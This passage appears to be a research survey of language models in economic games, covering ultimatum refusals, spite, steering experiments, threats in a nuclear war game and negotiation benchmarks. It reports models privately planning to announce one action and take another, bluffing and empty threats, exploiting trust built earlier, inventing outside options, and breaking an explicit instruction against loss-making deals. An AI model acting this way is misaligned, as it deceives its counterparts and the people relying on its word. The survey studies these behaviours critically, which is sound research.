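In an unfair split, the responder gets the small share, while an observer loses nothing. A responder may refuse because of how the proposer treated them, out of self-respect, or, in a longer game, to get a better offer next time. None of these reasons applies to an observer who never meets the players again.

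The costs also work differently. A responder gives up the offer itself, so refusing 10 costs less than refusing 40 and is more justified. If a responder refuses 10 and accepts 40, the reason could be the unfairness or the cost. In the observer's game, any split can come with any cost, so the two effects can be separated. This makes it a better test of how a model weighs fairness against money, but the model may weigh them differently when it receives the small share itself.

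Finally, a refusal in the ultimatum game makes the players equal, whereas punishment in the observer's game can widen the gap between the proposer and the recipient. It does so in every unfair split that Liu and colleagues used except 20:10, where the gap stays at 10 points.

One model, Qwen2.5 7B, has played both roles, in separate experiments. It refused offers below about a third of the pie in Bin Tareaf's standard game, but rarely punished as an observer in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Its behaviour as an observer was therefore a poor guide to its refusals, though the difference may be partly due to the prompts and the observers' personas.

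### Induced emotions and dark personalities

*Sparks of Rationality* tested how emotions affect a model playing the responder. It used pies of $5 to $15 and every whole-dollar offer below half, for a total of 47 unfair offers. The researchers induced sadness or disgust either by describing the feeling in the prompt or by adding a pattern associated with it to the model's internal activity while it was answering.

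Most of the models tested refused more unfair offers in the sadness and disgust conditions, as people do. The main exception was a version of Olmo3-7B without extended reasoning, where the effect was weaker or reversed. The payoffs and the proposer's behaviour were the same in every condition, so neither a change in fairness nor payoffs alone can explain the extra refusals.

Whether the models were in any sense sad is a separate question. When the prompt describes an emotion, the models tend to reason about it from the outside. In one example, a model works out that it should gamble, notes that the user wants it to show fear, and follows that instruction by declining the gamble. Changing a model's internal activity gives the reasoning itself an emotional tone, but across the study's tasks this affects choices less, and less reliably, than prompting does.

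The researchers suggest that the models follow the human pattern because the ultimatum game and its emotional effects are so well represented in training text. That would make the extra refusals a remembered pattern too. But another result from the same study shows that models don't always reproduce a well-known human pattern. People demand more money to sell an object than they would pay to buy it, and this effect must have appeared many times in the models' training text. Yet without any induced emotion, Qwen3-4B's average selling price was $5.17 and its average buying price was $7.89 for the same set of objects. All the other models tested also reversed the human pattern.

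Personality descriptions also change refusals, and can be used to ask a model to be spiteful. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025), in *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, used five profiles based on the "dark factor", a psychological measure of the tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense. They gave the profiles to 17 open models and had the models divide €40. Proposers chose between an even split and keeping €32. Responders always faced an offer of €8.

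| Profile in the prompt | Proposers who offered half | Responders who refused €8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely harms others and puts fairness above personal gain | 91% | 31% |
| Balances their own interests with those of others | 42% | 8% |
| Ruthless, and may enjoy the suffering of others | 17% | 25% |

Proposers offered an even split less often as their profiles became darker. Refusals were common at both ends of the range of profiles and rare in the middle. A fair-minded character has a reason to refuse €8 because the split is unfair, and a character who enjoys others' suffering has one because refusing takes €32 from the proposer. The character in the middle, who may act selfishly when it seems rational, usually takes the money. Because the two opposite motives led to similar refusal rates, a refusal alone doesn't show which one the model was acting out.

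Three quarters of the darkest responders accepted, but their profile also tells them to pursue their own interests ruthlessly, which is a reason to take €8. The refusals show that models can play a spiteful character when told to, but not that they are spiteful without such an instruction. Ferraz and colleagues also interpret the shifts as effects of the prompt rather than genuine motives.

The averages also combine very different models. Five of the 17 accepted the €8 under every profile, while an uncensored version of Llama 2 accepted it only 20% of the time. Six models refused more than half the time under at least one profile, and five of these did so even under the kindest one. The sixth, Qwen 2.5, refused more as the profile became darker, as a spiteful character would.

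Ferraz and colleagues compare the models with 4,166 people, who accepted the €8 about as often overall (81%, against 80% for the models). But the paper's results section describes people with darker personalities as refusing more, while its conclusion describes them as accepting more. Because of this contradiction, the study can't be used to judge whether the models' pattern across profiles matches people's.

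### Looking for causes inside the model

The evidence about motives so far comes from models' answers. Researchers can get better evidence about causes by directly changing a model's internal activity and seeing whether its choices change. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* used this method on Llama 3.1 8B, and the results pointed to a preference for equal splits.

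A further experiment in the study tested which of the features linked to the "generous" and "selfish" personas most affect how much the model gives. The model played the dictator game with the "generous" prompt, but the researchers replaced the activity of the selected features with values recorded under the "selfish" prompt. The average gift fell from 49% to 31%. Replacing only the features most active in multi-step reasoning tasks lowered the gift by 10 percentage points, while replacing only those most active in quick association or sentiment tasks lowered it by 1 point.

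The researchers also grouped features by the words they promote. Some promote words about strategy, such as "split", "equal" and "zero", and others promote words about feelings, such as "sorry", "hate" and "happy". Replacing the strategy features changed the gifts substantially, but replacing the feeling features had almost no effect.

This result is only indirect evidence against the view that emotion drives models' decisions about fairness. It comes from one small model in a game where the model has nobody to be angry with. The researchers also classed features that promote "refuse" and "reject" as feelings, and those features might strongly affect a responder's decisions. They adjusted the responder's features only as a single set, so the separate role of feelings in refusals remains untested.

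*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* examined refusals more directly in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, which began to accept offers at about 30 out of 100. The features most active during play concerned payoffs in social settings, game theory and the language of offers and counteroffers. A less active feature concerned descriptions of experimental procedures and the tasks of research participants.

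So the model seems to represent the prompt as an economic experiment, which it would need to do to recall how such experiments turn out. But any careful reader would recognise the experiment too, and a feature can be active without influencing the answer. A stronger test would switch off the features for game theory and research studies. If the threshold of 30 then disappeared while the model could still work out the payoffs correctly, that would be good evidence of a remembered pattern.

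The researchers also recorded the model's internal activity when it accepted and when it refused, and found the direction that best separated the two. By pushing the activity along that direction with varying strength, they could set the threshold anywhere from about 30 to 60.

They describe this direction as altruism and count every accepted offer as an altruistic choice. That label is hard to justify, because a responder who cares only about money would also accept every positive offer. With a threshold near 60, the model refuses even an equal split, which a dislike of inequality can't explain. The direction clearly influences whether the model accepts, but that doesn't explain why the model refuses low offers without intervention.

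Ordinary text had a similar effect. The researchers put six worked examples of the game in the prompt, with reasoning, and varied how many ended in acceptance. The threshold ranged from roughly 10 to 40 as a result. Such a large shift from six examples fits the idea that the model learns what a normal refusal is from whatever text it has seen, and it doesn't look like the result of a firm preference.

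### Is "spite" the right word?

Economists define spite in different ways. By the broad definition of Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, anyone who refuses a positive offer has some spite, which includes both the people and the models that give up a payoff to refuse low offers. The word is more informative if it means harming someone who has done nothing wrong, when the harm doesn't make the outcome more equal.

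Testing for this kind of spite requires a game with no norm to enforce, such as a money-burning game, in which two players receive equal sums and one can pay a little to destroy part of the other's money. Most punishment games do have a norm to enforce. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) includes a game in which two players start with 100 points each, and anything they give to the other doubles. The model gives 50 points, its partner gives nothing, and the model can then pay 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. Paying punishes a selfish act, narrows the gap between them from 150 points to 126, and harms the partner, so a model that pays could have any of the three motives.

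The even splits in *Outraged AI* come closer to separating fairness from spite. The proposer has treated the recipient fairly, but the observer can still destroy the proposer's 15 points, and in one round can do so without giving up any points. A spiteful observer with *s* = 0.5 would give up as many as 7 points to do this, and as many as 8 to destroy the 16 points of a slightly unfair proposer. Spite therefore predicts almost the same amount of punishment in both cases. But Liu and colleagues found a sharp jump, from general acceptance of 15:15 to near-certain punishment of 16:14.

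Envy would also have given the observers a reason to punish fair proposers, because an observer has only 10 points while the other two players have 15 each. The models' restraint is good evidence that they weren't simply looking for a chance to harm someone better off. But the game calls the action punishment, and a model may leave a fair proposer alone because there is nothing to punish. A money-burning game with neutral labels, such as "Option A" and "Option B", would be a better test of spite.

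Bin Tareaf's 40-point version is another test of spite, if a refusal there leaves the proposer with nothing. A responder who refuses offers below 25 in the standard game out of spite has an *s* of about a third, and should refuse offers below 55 when refusing earns 40 points. A responder with a threshold of 33 in the standard game should refuse offers below 60. The four models that refused low offers and accepted better ones in the standard game all accepted an even split in the 40-point version, with thresholds of 10, 33, 40 and 45, well below the levels expected from spite.

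Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5-7B refused almost every offer, including even splits, which resembles spite. Refusing an even split costs both players the same amount, so only someone who cared more about the other's loss than about their own gain would do it. Such a player would never offer half as the proposer, but Qwen1.5-7B offers exactly half, so a habit of answering "reject" explains its refusals better than spite does.

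Some people refuse low offers but share nothing in the dictator game, which is evidence of spite. A similar mismatch is weaker evidence in a model. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing as a dictator in Polachek and colleagues' experiment, yet it punished other players' slightly unfair splits in *Outraged AI*. The two games may simply have led it to draw on different kinds of text, one about rational players who keep the money and the other about outraged observers who punish.

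Fairness and memory are harder to separate, because most writing about the ultimatum game is about fairness. Repeating the experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher with models would help, since none of the model experiments above varies the proposer's alternatives. If a model refused just as often when the proposer had no choice, it would not be punishing unfair conduct. If it refused less often, it might still be repeating the published result, so researchers would also need to test an unfamiliar version of the game, with a different story, different numbers and no mention of proposers or responders.

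## Do models carry out the threats they announce?

In the largest experiment on the subject, people carried out 43% of their threats when the other player defied them. No comparable figure exists for language models, because no published experiment appears to have let a model threaten to reject a low offer and then made it that offer. Researchers have measured more broadly whether models do what they say they will do, and a simulation of a nuclear crisis contains several hundred explicit threats. Both provide evidence about threats in bargaining, but it is less direct than their headline numbers make it seem.

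### Announcements that researchers assigned

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games for three to five players. The prompt told the model that it had publicly announced a certain action, listed the other players' announcements, and asked what it would actually do. The announcements were not binding and did not affect payoffs. The researchers assigned each possible announcement in turn, instead of letting the model choose, so that all nine models faced the same situations. On average, the models departed from the assigned announcement in 56.6% of cases.

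Much of this apparently widespread dishonesty follows from the announcements the researchers assigned. In one of the games, each player has 5 tokens and can put any number of them into a common pot. The pot grows by half and is then split equally. In a group of three, a player gets back half a token for each one contributed, so a player always ends up with more tokens by contributing nothing. The assigned announcements covered every amount from 0 to 5 equally often. A player who ignored the announcement and always contributed nothing would therefore break it five times in six, or 83% of the time. The same reasoning gives about 67% across all six games.

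| Player | Broke the announcement, all six games | Broke the announcement, common-pot game |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores announcements and maximises its payoff | about 67% | 83% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54% | 29% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 0% |

GPT-5-mini departed from its announcements exactly as often as a player that ignored them would. Qwen3-30B contributed the amount it had announced every time in the common-pot game, even though any amount above zero left it worse off. Claude, Llama and DeepSeek's model departed from their announcements less often than GPT-5-mini but more often than Qwen3-30B.

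The prompt also pushed the models towards breaking their word. The rules of each game end with the goal of maximising the player's payout, and the system message repeats it. A model that follows these instructions will break an assigned announcement whenever another action has a higher payout. Shi and colleagues argue that models willing to break assigned commitments would probably break their own as well. This is plausible but not certain, because a model that writes its own announcement can choose one it is willing to keep.

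Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the models' reasoning in 20,428 of the cases where they broke their announcements, on a scale from no mention of the announcement to an explicit strategic argument for deviating. For most models, most ratings were low, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the models usually maximise their payoff without reflecting on the promise. But the prompt asked for only "brief reasoning", so a model may have left out the announcement to save space.

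### Plans, announcements and actions

In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote their own announcements. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick played ten rounds of the same six games in groups of five. In each round, a model wrote a private plan and then a public announcement before choosing its action. It then saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

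How reliably each model carried out its announcements depended on the game. Claude kept every announcement in a game where the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, but broke 62% in a game where one player has to accept a loss to spare the whole group a larger one. GPT-5.2 broke 15% in the effort game and 97% in the diner's dilemma, where five people split a restaurant bill equally and each does best by ordering the expensive dish. Llama broke between 10% and 99% across games.

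In the games with the most broken announcements, the models had planned over 90% of the breaches, writing privately that they would announce one thing and do another. The exception was GPT-5.2 in the game about making a sacrifice for the group, where only 4.5% of its breaches were planned. These percentages may be somewhat inflated because the prompt for the final decision repeats the model's plan, but that can't explain why the announcement differed from the plan.

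A record of plans would help researchers tell a bluff from a change of mind, as the private forecasts do in the largest human experiment. A responder that announces a minimum of 40 but privately intends to take any offer is bluffing. If it planned to refuse an offer of 20 and then accepts it, it has failed to carry out its plan.

Models can also become more honest without changing what they do. When Shi and colleagues mixed Claude and GPT-5.2 in the diner's dilemma, both models announced the cheap dish in about 90% of cases in the first round and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they were still ordering the expensive dish, but now they announced it. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, although their earnings did not increase. Similarly, a responder could improve its record of carrying out threats just by making fewer of them.

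The models also seemed to treat announcements differently. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round, while the others earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and the others earned 2.62 each. One would expect these payoffs if the majority always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one in roughly a third of rounds with GPT-5.2 and half of rounds with Claude. Shi and colleagues infer that Llama treats announcements as commitments and lets them guide its choice, whereas GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk.

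This reading fits the mixed groups better than the Llama-only groups, where agents kept announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. That behavior is hard to reconcile with a belief that announcements are binding. If some models do believe this, though, a bluffed threat would work better against them than against other models, and an experiment that pairs a model only with copies of itself would miss the difference.

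Mismatches between words and actions also appear in more recent models. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had supposedly gone, let each apologise, and then asked for their next move. Mistral Large 3 apologised even after its partner had exploited it, then defected although the partner cooperated. In a second experiment, an apology could include compensation. When GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro had defected against a cooperating partner and paid compensation, both sides cooperated afterwards. Paid apologies from Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral did not lead to mutual cooperation. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) likewise describes models in aggregate as "unreliable deal partners" in games where they trade votes for rewards in private messages.

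### Why backing down differs from breaking a promise

These results are mostly about promises and statements of intent, and a model that breaks its promises may still carry out its threats. Breaking a promise usually harms the other player, while abandoning a threat usually helps them. In the five-player diner's dilemma, the expensive dish gives 5 more units of enjoyment than the cheap one and adds 6 to the shared bill.

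| What the player said and did | Effect on the player, compared with keeping its word | Effect on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to order the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one | gains 3.8 | each loses 1.2 |
| Threatened to refuse anything under 40, accepted 20 out of 100 | gains 20 | the proposer gains 80 |

A diner who breaks the promise gains at the others' expense, but a responder who backs down from the threat spares both sides a loss. The proposer, whom the threat was meant to hurt, gains most.

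A purely selfish player therefore breaks both promises and threats when it will not meet the others again. A kind player keeps the promise and drops the threat. A player that hates unequal splits may refuse the 20, but it would have done so without making a threat. Only a player that cares about keeping its word for its own sake has a reason to honour both because it said so. People seem to lean towards kindness. The Stockholm students in the human experiment kept all ten of their explicit promises but carried out only one of five threats.

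Shi and colleagues call breaking an announcement selfish if it benefits the player and harms the group, and win-win if it benefits the player without harming the group. Models took 73% of the available opportunities for win-win breaches but only 38% of those for selfish ones. If the group's welfare is the total paid out, accepting 20 after threatening to refuse would count as win-win, because it raises that total from 0 to 100. If models treated threats like the other announcements in this category, they would back down about three times out of four.

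That extrapolation is loose. The two kinds of opportunity arose mostly in different games, so the gap between 73% and 38% may reflect the games as much as any concern for the group. None of the announcements was a threat either, because they were unconditional and the model did not make them in order to change anyone's behaviour.

A model can also fail to carry out a threat because it lacks the tools to do so. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls a promise an empty commitment when nothing in the agent's tools could fulfil it, such as a reminder for tomorrow from a chatbot that only runs when the user writes. Similarly, if a model threatens to buy elsewhere but cannot contact another seller, its failure to leave should not count against its follow-through rate.

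### Signals and actions in a simulated nuclear crisis

The largest collection of threats by language models comes from a war game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself once.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then gave a public signal and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The signal announced an immediate action and included a conditional statement about what the model would do later. The actions came from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to strategic nuclear war. Payne scored each option between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions. Both sides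 moved at the same time. They saw each other's signals one turn later, with a record of whether earlier signals had matched actions.

Payne counts an action as matching if it scored within 50 points of the signal.

| Model | Matched the signal | Went further than the signal | Fell short of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
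| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Payne puts the overall match rate at about 70%. This rate includes cases where a model announces restraint and then shows it, as GPT-5.2 in particular often did in games without a deadline, so it doesn't measure how often models carry out their threats.

The 50-point margin is also generous at the lower end of the ladder, where scores are close together. A full-scale conventional assault scores 80 and large military exercises score 40, so a state that announced an assault but only held exercises, four steps lower, would count as having kept its word. Among the nuclear options, neighbouring scores are often 100 or more apart, so a retreat of a single step would usually count as a mismatch.

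How often Claude did what it signaled depended on how far the conflict had gone. At scores below 200, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500, they matched 27% of the time, and in 70% of cases Claude acted more aggressively than it had announced. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust while the stakes are low and exploiting it later. Part of the pattern may arise because Payne appears to group the turns by the action taken. If Claude announced a nuclear strike and then did something mild, that turn would fall in the lowest group, so the upper groups would contain few bluffs whatever Claude's strategy was. Grouping the turns by what the model had announced would measure follow-through.

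### What happened to 285 conditional threats

Payne's appendix separately covers conditional threats, statements of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The models made 285 of them. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn in 77 cases (27%) and held steady or escalated in the other 208.

GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats, Claude 34, and Gemini 10. GPT-5.2 played longer games than Claude, but it also made about five times as many threats per turn. Opponents de-escalated after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's.

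These percentages measure how often the opponent gave way. The appendix does not report how often the threatening model followed through when the opponent didn't give way. Readers can't calculate that rate from the 208 threats that failed to produce a retreat, because an opponent can keep fighting without triggering the threat. For example, a model might threaten to respond to a nuclear strike while its opponent simply continues a conventional attack. Some of the threats were also too vague to check. In one game, GPT-5.2 warned that it would "respond with appropriate measures" if its opponent advanced further or used nuclear weapons, and almost any action would fit that description.

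It's also unclear how many of the 77 retreats the threats caused. Opponents de-escalated at a similar rate, 25%, after nuclear-level actions in general, and Payne gives no figure for ordinary turns without a threat.

Payne nevertheless concludes that GPT-5.2 consistently failed to act on its threats, while Claude's actions matched its signals more closely. For example, in the game with the "appropriate measures" warning, Claude used a tactical nuclear weapon on the same turn that GPT-5.2 only announced it was considering nuclear weapons. In its private reasoning, Claude described this as the moment to expose its opponent's pretensions as hollow.

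The totals support the contrast only weakly. GPT-5.2 matched its signals slightly more often than Claude did, but it also fell short of them in 15% of turns, compared with 11% for Claude. The models also rated their opponents' resolve, which Payne's instructions define partly as following through on conditional threats. They rated GPT-5.2 as highly credible 51% of the time and Claude 46%. Payne's explanation is that opponents trusted GPT-5.2 to hold back, as it mostly said it would. That may be right, but the ratings are opponents' impressions of a model's behaviour over many turns, and they don't show what it did when an opponent defied a particular threat.

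GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when a scenario had a deadline. It lost all four of its games against the other models when there was no deadline, and its actions averaged 78 on the ladder. In the eight games with a deadline, it won six and the average rose to 200. In one game with a 20-turn limit, it signalled a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional operation. On turn 19 it signalled a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes and chose that action. One of the simulation's random accidents then turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack for that turn, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it said.

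So a model's record of empty threats poorly predicted what it would do when it was about to lose. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may partly explain the change. In the scenario just described, the leader is also told that defeat means the destruction of the regime and that "all options must be considered".

Payne has published the code and the full results of the games, so another researcher could calculate the follow-through rate that the appendix lacks. They would need to go through the 285 threats, mark those whose condition the opponent later met, and check what the threatening model did next.

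### From a war game to a bargaining table

Even that rate would be limited evidence about bargaining, because carrying out a threat has different consequences in the two settings. A responder who rejects 20 out of 100 loses 20 for certain. In Payne's simulation, the side that acts more aggressively on a given turn gains territory, and territory decides the winner. Escalation wears down both sides' forces, but carrying out a threat may still be a leader's best move. The simulation is therefore like an ultimatum game in which refusing sometimes pays more than accepting the offer.

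Backing down also has different consequences. Territory is zero-sum, so when one side retreats, the other gains. In the ultimatum game, both players lose the 100 points when a responder rejects an offer, but a territorial conflict has no such shared loss for a model to avoid by backing down. This may be one reason the models never chose any of the eight options for giving ground. The mildest action they took was returning to their starting positions, in 7% of choices.

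Reputation also matters far more in the war game. The open-ended games could last 40 turns, and each side saw the other's recent signals and actions, so a model might carry out a threat on turn 5 to be believed on turn 10. A responder deciding on an offer in a single-round ultimatum game has no later turn in which being believed would help. The war game is more informative about repeated bargaining, such as between a buyer and a seller who meet every month.

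The prompts also asked for a conditional statement of resolve on every turn, so the 285 threats don't show how often models threaten unprompted. They described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and prone to bravado, which partly explains Gemini's remarks about using its unpredictable reputation as a tool. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its distinctive style in either role. That is a fair answer about the differences between models, but we still don't know how any of them would threaten without a role.

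Despite those limits, the simulation shows that a model can publicly threaten one action and privately choose another, and that it can use an opponent's record of bluffing when deciding what to do. In several games, a model's private reasoning included the other side's unfulfilled threats as a reason to press on. Any model that makes empty threats in repeated negotiations risks facing a counterpart that presses on for the same reason.

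### The missing experiment

Several bargaining studies come close to testing threats of refusal. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of Gemma 3 12B negotiate over road space, one for self-driving cars and the other for human drivers. The agents had five rounds to make compatible demands, and 330 of the 1,080 negotiations ended without agreement. Their messages were labelled with terms such as "acknowledge", "push" and "threat", but the results do not show how often an agent that made a threat then held firm.

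In that game, whether an agent gains or loses by refusing an offer also depends on the round. If the two groups of vehicles are equally dense, each gets half of the road when talks fail. Every round of delay reduces the value of any outcome by 10%, so half of the road after five rounds is worth 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.33. An agent that refuses 40% of the road in the opening round and never reaches a deal loses about 0.07. If it refuses 40% in the last round, it comes out ahead, because it gets half of the road at the same discount. A single count of threats carried out would combine refusals that hurt the agent with refusals that help it.

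Other studies address related questions. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some negotiating models, most often OpenAI's o4-mini, invented outside options. This is close to bluffing about walking away, since a buyer who claims to have a better offer elsewhere implies that they will take it. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) uses scenarios with explicit threats and a stated cost of carrying them out, but the model acts for the threatened side.

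A direct test would be cheap to run. The model plays the responder in a single-round ultimatum game with an outside option of 0 and writes a message to the proposer before the offer. The researchers then set the offer at random, so that every threat has the same chance of being followed by an offer below its limit and no proposer can pick out the bluffs.

The follow-through rate would also need a comparison group, because some models refuse low offers without having threatened anything. Suppose a model threatens to refuse anything under 40 and then refuses an offer of 20 in 60% of games. If it refuses the same offer in 55% of games where it can't send a message, the threat has added little. If it refuses in only 5% of those games, the words of the threat, or the act of writing them, have made a large difference. Some of Bin Tareaf's small models might refuse about as often with or without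 a threat, since they turned down low offers in games with no messages.

The researchers could also ask the model for a private plan before its message, as in *When Agents Lie*, to find out which threats it planned to carry out. They should run the test with and without an instruction to maximise the payoff. With that instruction, GPT-5-mini broke assigned announcements about as often as a player that ignored them.

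## Do negotiating models walk away from bad deals?

Recent language models rarely accept a deal that leaves them worse off than no deal, at least when they haggle over a single price and the prompt states their limit. Negotiation benchmarks mostly measure whether models avoid such deals, which is different from whether they carry out a threat to leave.

### Two reasons to leave

Suppose a model is selling a used laptop that a dealer would buy for $900. This outside option sets the lowest price the model should accept, called its reservation price. Another buyer makes a final offer.

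| Buyer's last price | What the seller said earlier | Result of selling instead of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| $850 | nothing about leaving | $50 worse off |
| $1,050 | nothing about leaving | $150 better off |
| $1,050 | it would leave if offered less than $1,100 | $150 better off, but the threat was empty |

A seller can avoid bad deals just by comparing the price with its limit. It would then reject $850, which is below the limit, but accept $1,050, which is above it, even if that meant breaking its word after threatening to leave. A model could therefore do perfectly on the usual test and still back down from every threat that would lose it money to carry out.

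Rejecting an offer ends a one-shot ultimatum game, but in a longer negotiation a model can turn down a price and keep bargaining. A seller with a $900 minimum loses nothing by turning down $850 in an early round if the buyer later offers $1,050. Walking out over the $850 offer might cost the seller $150, even though the offer was bad. The cost of leaving depends on what the buyer would eventually have paid, which researchers know only if they set both sides' limits themselves.

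### How often models accept a loss

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues had five models negotiate over 600 products. Each model bought from and sold to all five, including a copy of itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations of up to ten rounds. For 200 of the products, the seller's minimum price was above the buyer's maximum, so any sale would leave at least one side worse off than no sale. Either side could quit, in which case both earned zero.

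In these hopeless cases, buyers took a loss at most 0.4% of the time. Sellers did so more often, except for OpenAI's o3, which never did. GPT-4.1 took a loss as a seller in 2.3% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 1.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 0.7% and DeepSeek-V3 in 0.6%. When a profitable sale was possible, every model took a loss less than 1% of the time.

When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of the hopeless cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. Bergemann and colleagues paired each seller with the five buyers equally often, so the losses against o3 alone account for GPT-4.1's overall rate of 2.3%. GPT-4.1 must therefore have made all of its loss-making sales to o3, and the same is true of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

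They think o3's hard bargaining pressured the weaker sellers into bad deals. As a buyer, o3 conceded less per round than any other model. The results don't show whether it also threatened to leave, so the sellers may have been responding to its prices, its words or both.

The prompt also included the models' limit, the formula for their gain, a ban on deals at a loss and an instruction to calculate the gain before deciding. GPT-4.1 therefore broke an explicit instruction when it made deals at a loss against o3, and a model with vaguer instructions might do worse.

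### Who ended the talks?

A model can avoid a bad deal without walking away, by refusing offers until the other side gives up. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records who ended each negotiation. In its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, each of 13 models negotiated a price 1,800 times, including 600 cases in which no deal could benefit both sides. The counterpart was a program with fixed rules, and GPT-5.2 only put the program's decisions into words.

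Twelve of the models never made a deal in the hopeless cases, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one (0.17%). The program never agreed to a price beyond its own limit, so any deal in these cases would have been a loss for the tested model. The table shows results for seven of the models.

| Model | Ended the talks itself when no deal was possible | Reached a deal when one was possible | Share of the available gain it captured |
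|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.7% | 99.3% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 99.7% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 99.2% | 61% |
| GLM-5.1 | 19.0% | 95.1% | 69% |
| Grok 4.20 | 44.3% | 99.1% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.7% | 97.1% | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 52.2% | 19% |

Most of the models seldom walked out of a hopeless negotiation. The program they were negotiating with usually left first, which its rules allowed from about halfway through. Staying isn't necessarily a weakness, because the models couldn't see the program's limit and lost nothing by waiting for a better offer, since leaving late was worth as much as leaving early. But when the program leaves first, the benchmark can't show whether the model would have left.

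In another version, Zhang and colleagues charged $8 for each negotiation and $1 for each round. Claude Opus 4.6 still turned a starting balance of $100 into an average of about $416 over 50 negotiations. This average comes from only four runs, but it gives no sign that being slow to walk away was expensive.

Whenever the program made an offer, the benchmark also showed the model how much it would earn by accepting, so a loss-making offer came with a negative number.

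Some models offered prices that broke their own limits. In the 600 hopeless cases, Qwen3.6-Plus did this in 37, Grok 4.20 in 27 and GLM-5.1 in 24. Only one of these cases ended in a deal, because the other prices still didn't meet the program's limit. The near-absence of loss-making deals was therefore partly luck, since a program with a slightly less demanding limit could have accepted some of those offers.

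### Leaving when a deal was possible

GPT-4o-mini walked out of every negotiation in which no deal was possible, but it also walked out of 574 of the 1,200 in which one was. Deals were easy to find in those 1,200, since a simple program that moved 30% of the way towards its limit with each offer reached one in 99.9% of them.

In one of these negotiations, GPT-4o-mini was selling with a minimum price of 30.9 to a buyer who would pay up to 51.6. It opened at 90 and left after a single counter-offer, saying it could not accept a price below its minimum. Any price between the two limits would have benefited both sides.

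Like costly refusals, these exits left the model with less money than it could have earned, but they look more like poor bargaining than resolve. In a further test by Zhang and colleagues, the prompt revealed the other side's exact limit. GPT-5 captured 97% of the available gain. GPT-4o-mini captured only 18% and still failed to reach a deal about 40% of the time, so uncertainty about the limit can't explain its failures in this test.

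A model can also leave too often and still make bad deals. In a version with business costs, GPT-4o-mini failed to reach a deal in 66% of 192 negotiations and lost money on about a third of the deals it made. Claude Opus 4.6 made no losing deals. The business costs may explain part of GPT-4o-mini's losses, because it never broke its limit in the main experiment, and two of the simple programs also lost money on a few deals.

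A missed deal doesn't always mean that the model walked out. GLM-5.1 reached a deal in every feasible negotiation as a buyer but in only 90% as a seller. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong sellers walk away from offers they would have accepted as buyers, but their totals point to a different explanation for GLM-5.1. The model itself ended only one or two of the feasible negotiations, and the program playing the buyer ended nearly all of the other 57 or so that failed. The program could leave only when the model's latest offer was above its limit, so GLM-5.1 lost these deals by asking for more than the buyer could pay.

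Conceding quickly doesn't prevent missed deals either. In the tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer but missed 13.6% of the possible deals, while o3 conceded slowest and missed 2%. In the deals each model made, Flash captured 24% of the gain and o3 captured 47%.

### Negotiations with people

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared models with business school students from negotiation courses. The students bargained with GPT-5 over the price of a property and, in a separate exercise, over the terms of a job. They reached a deal in 92.1% of 89 property negotiations and 92.7% of 55 job negotiations. GPT-5 got at least as large a share of the gains as the students did.

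Eleven of the 144 negotiations ended without a deal, but the deal rates don't show whether the student or GPT-5 refused, or whether either of them lost anything by refusing. The rates also can't be compared directly with those in the other two experiments, which used different products, limits and rules.

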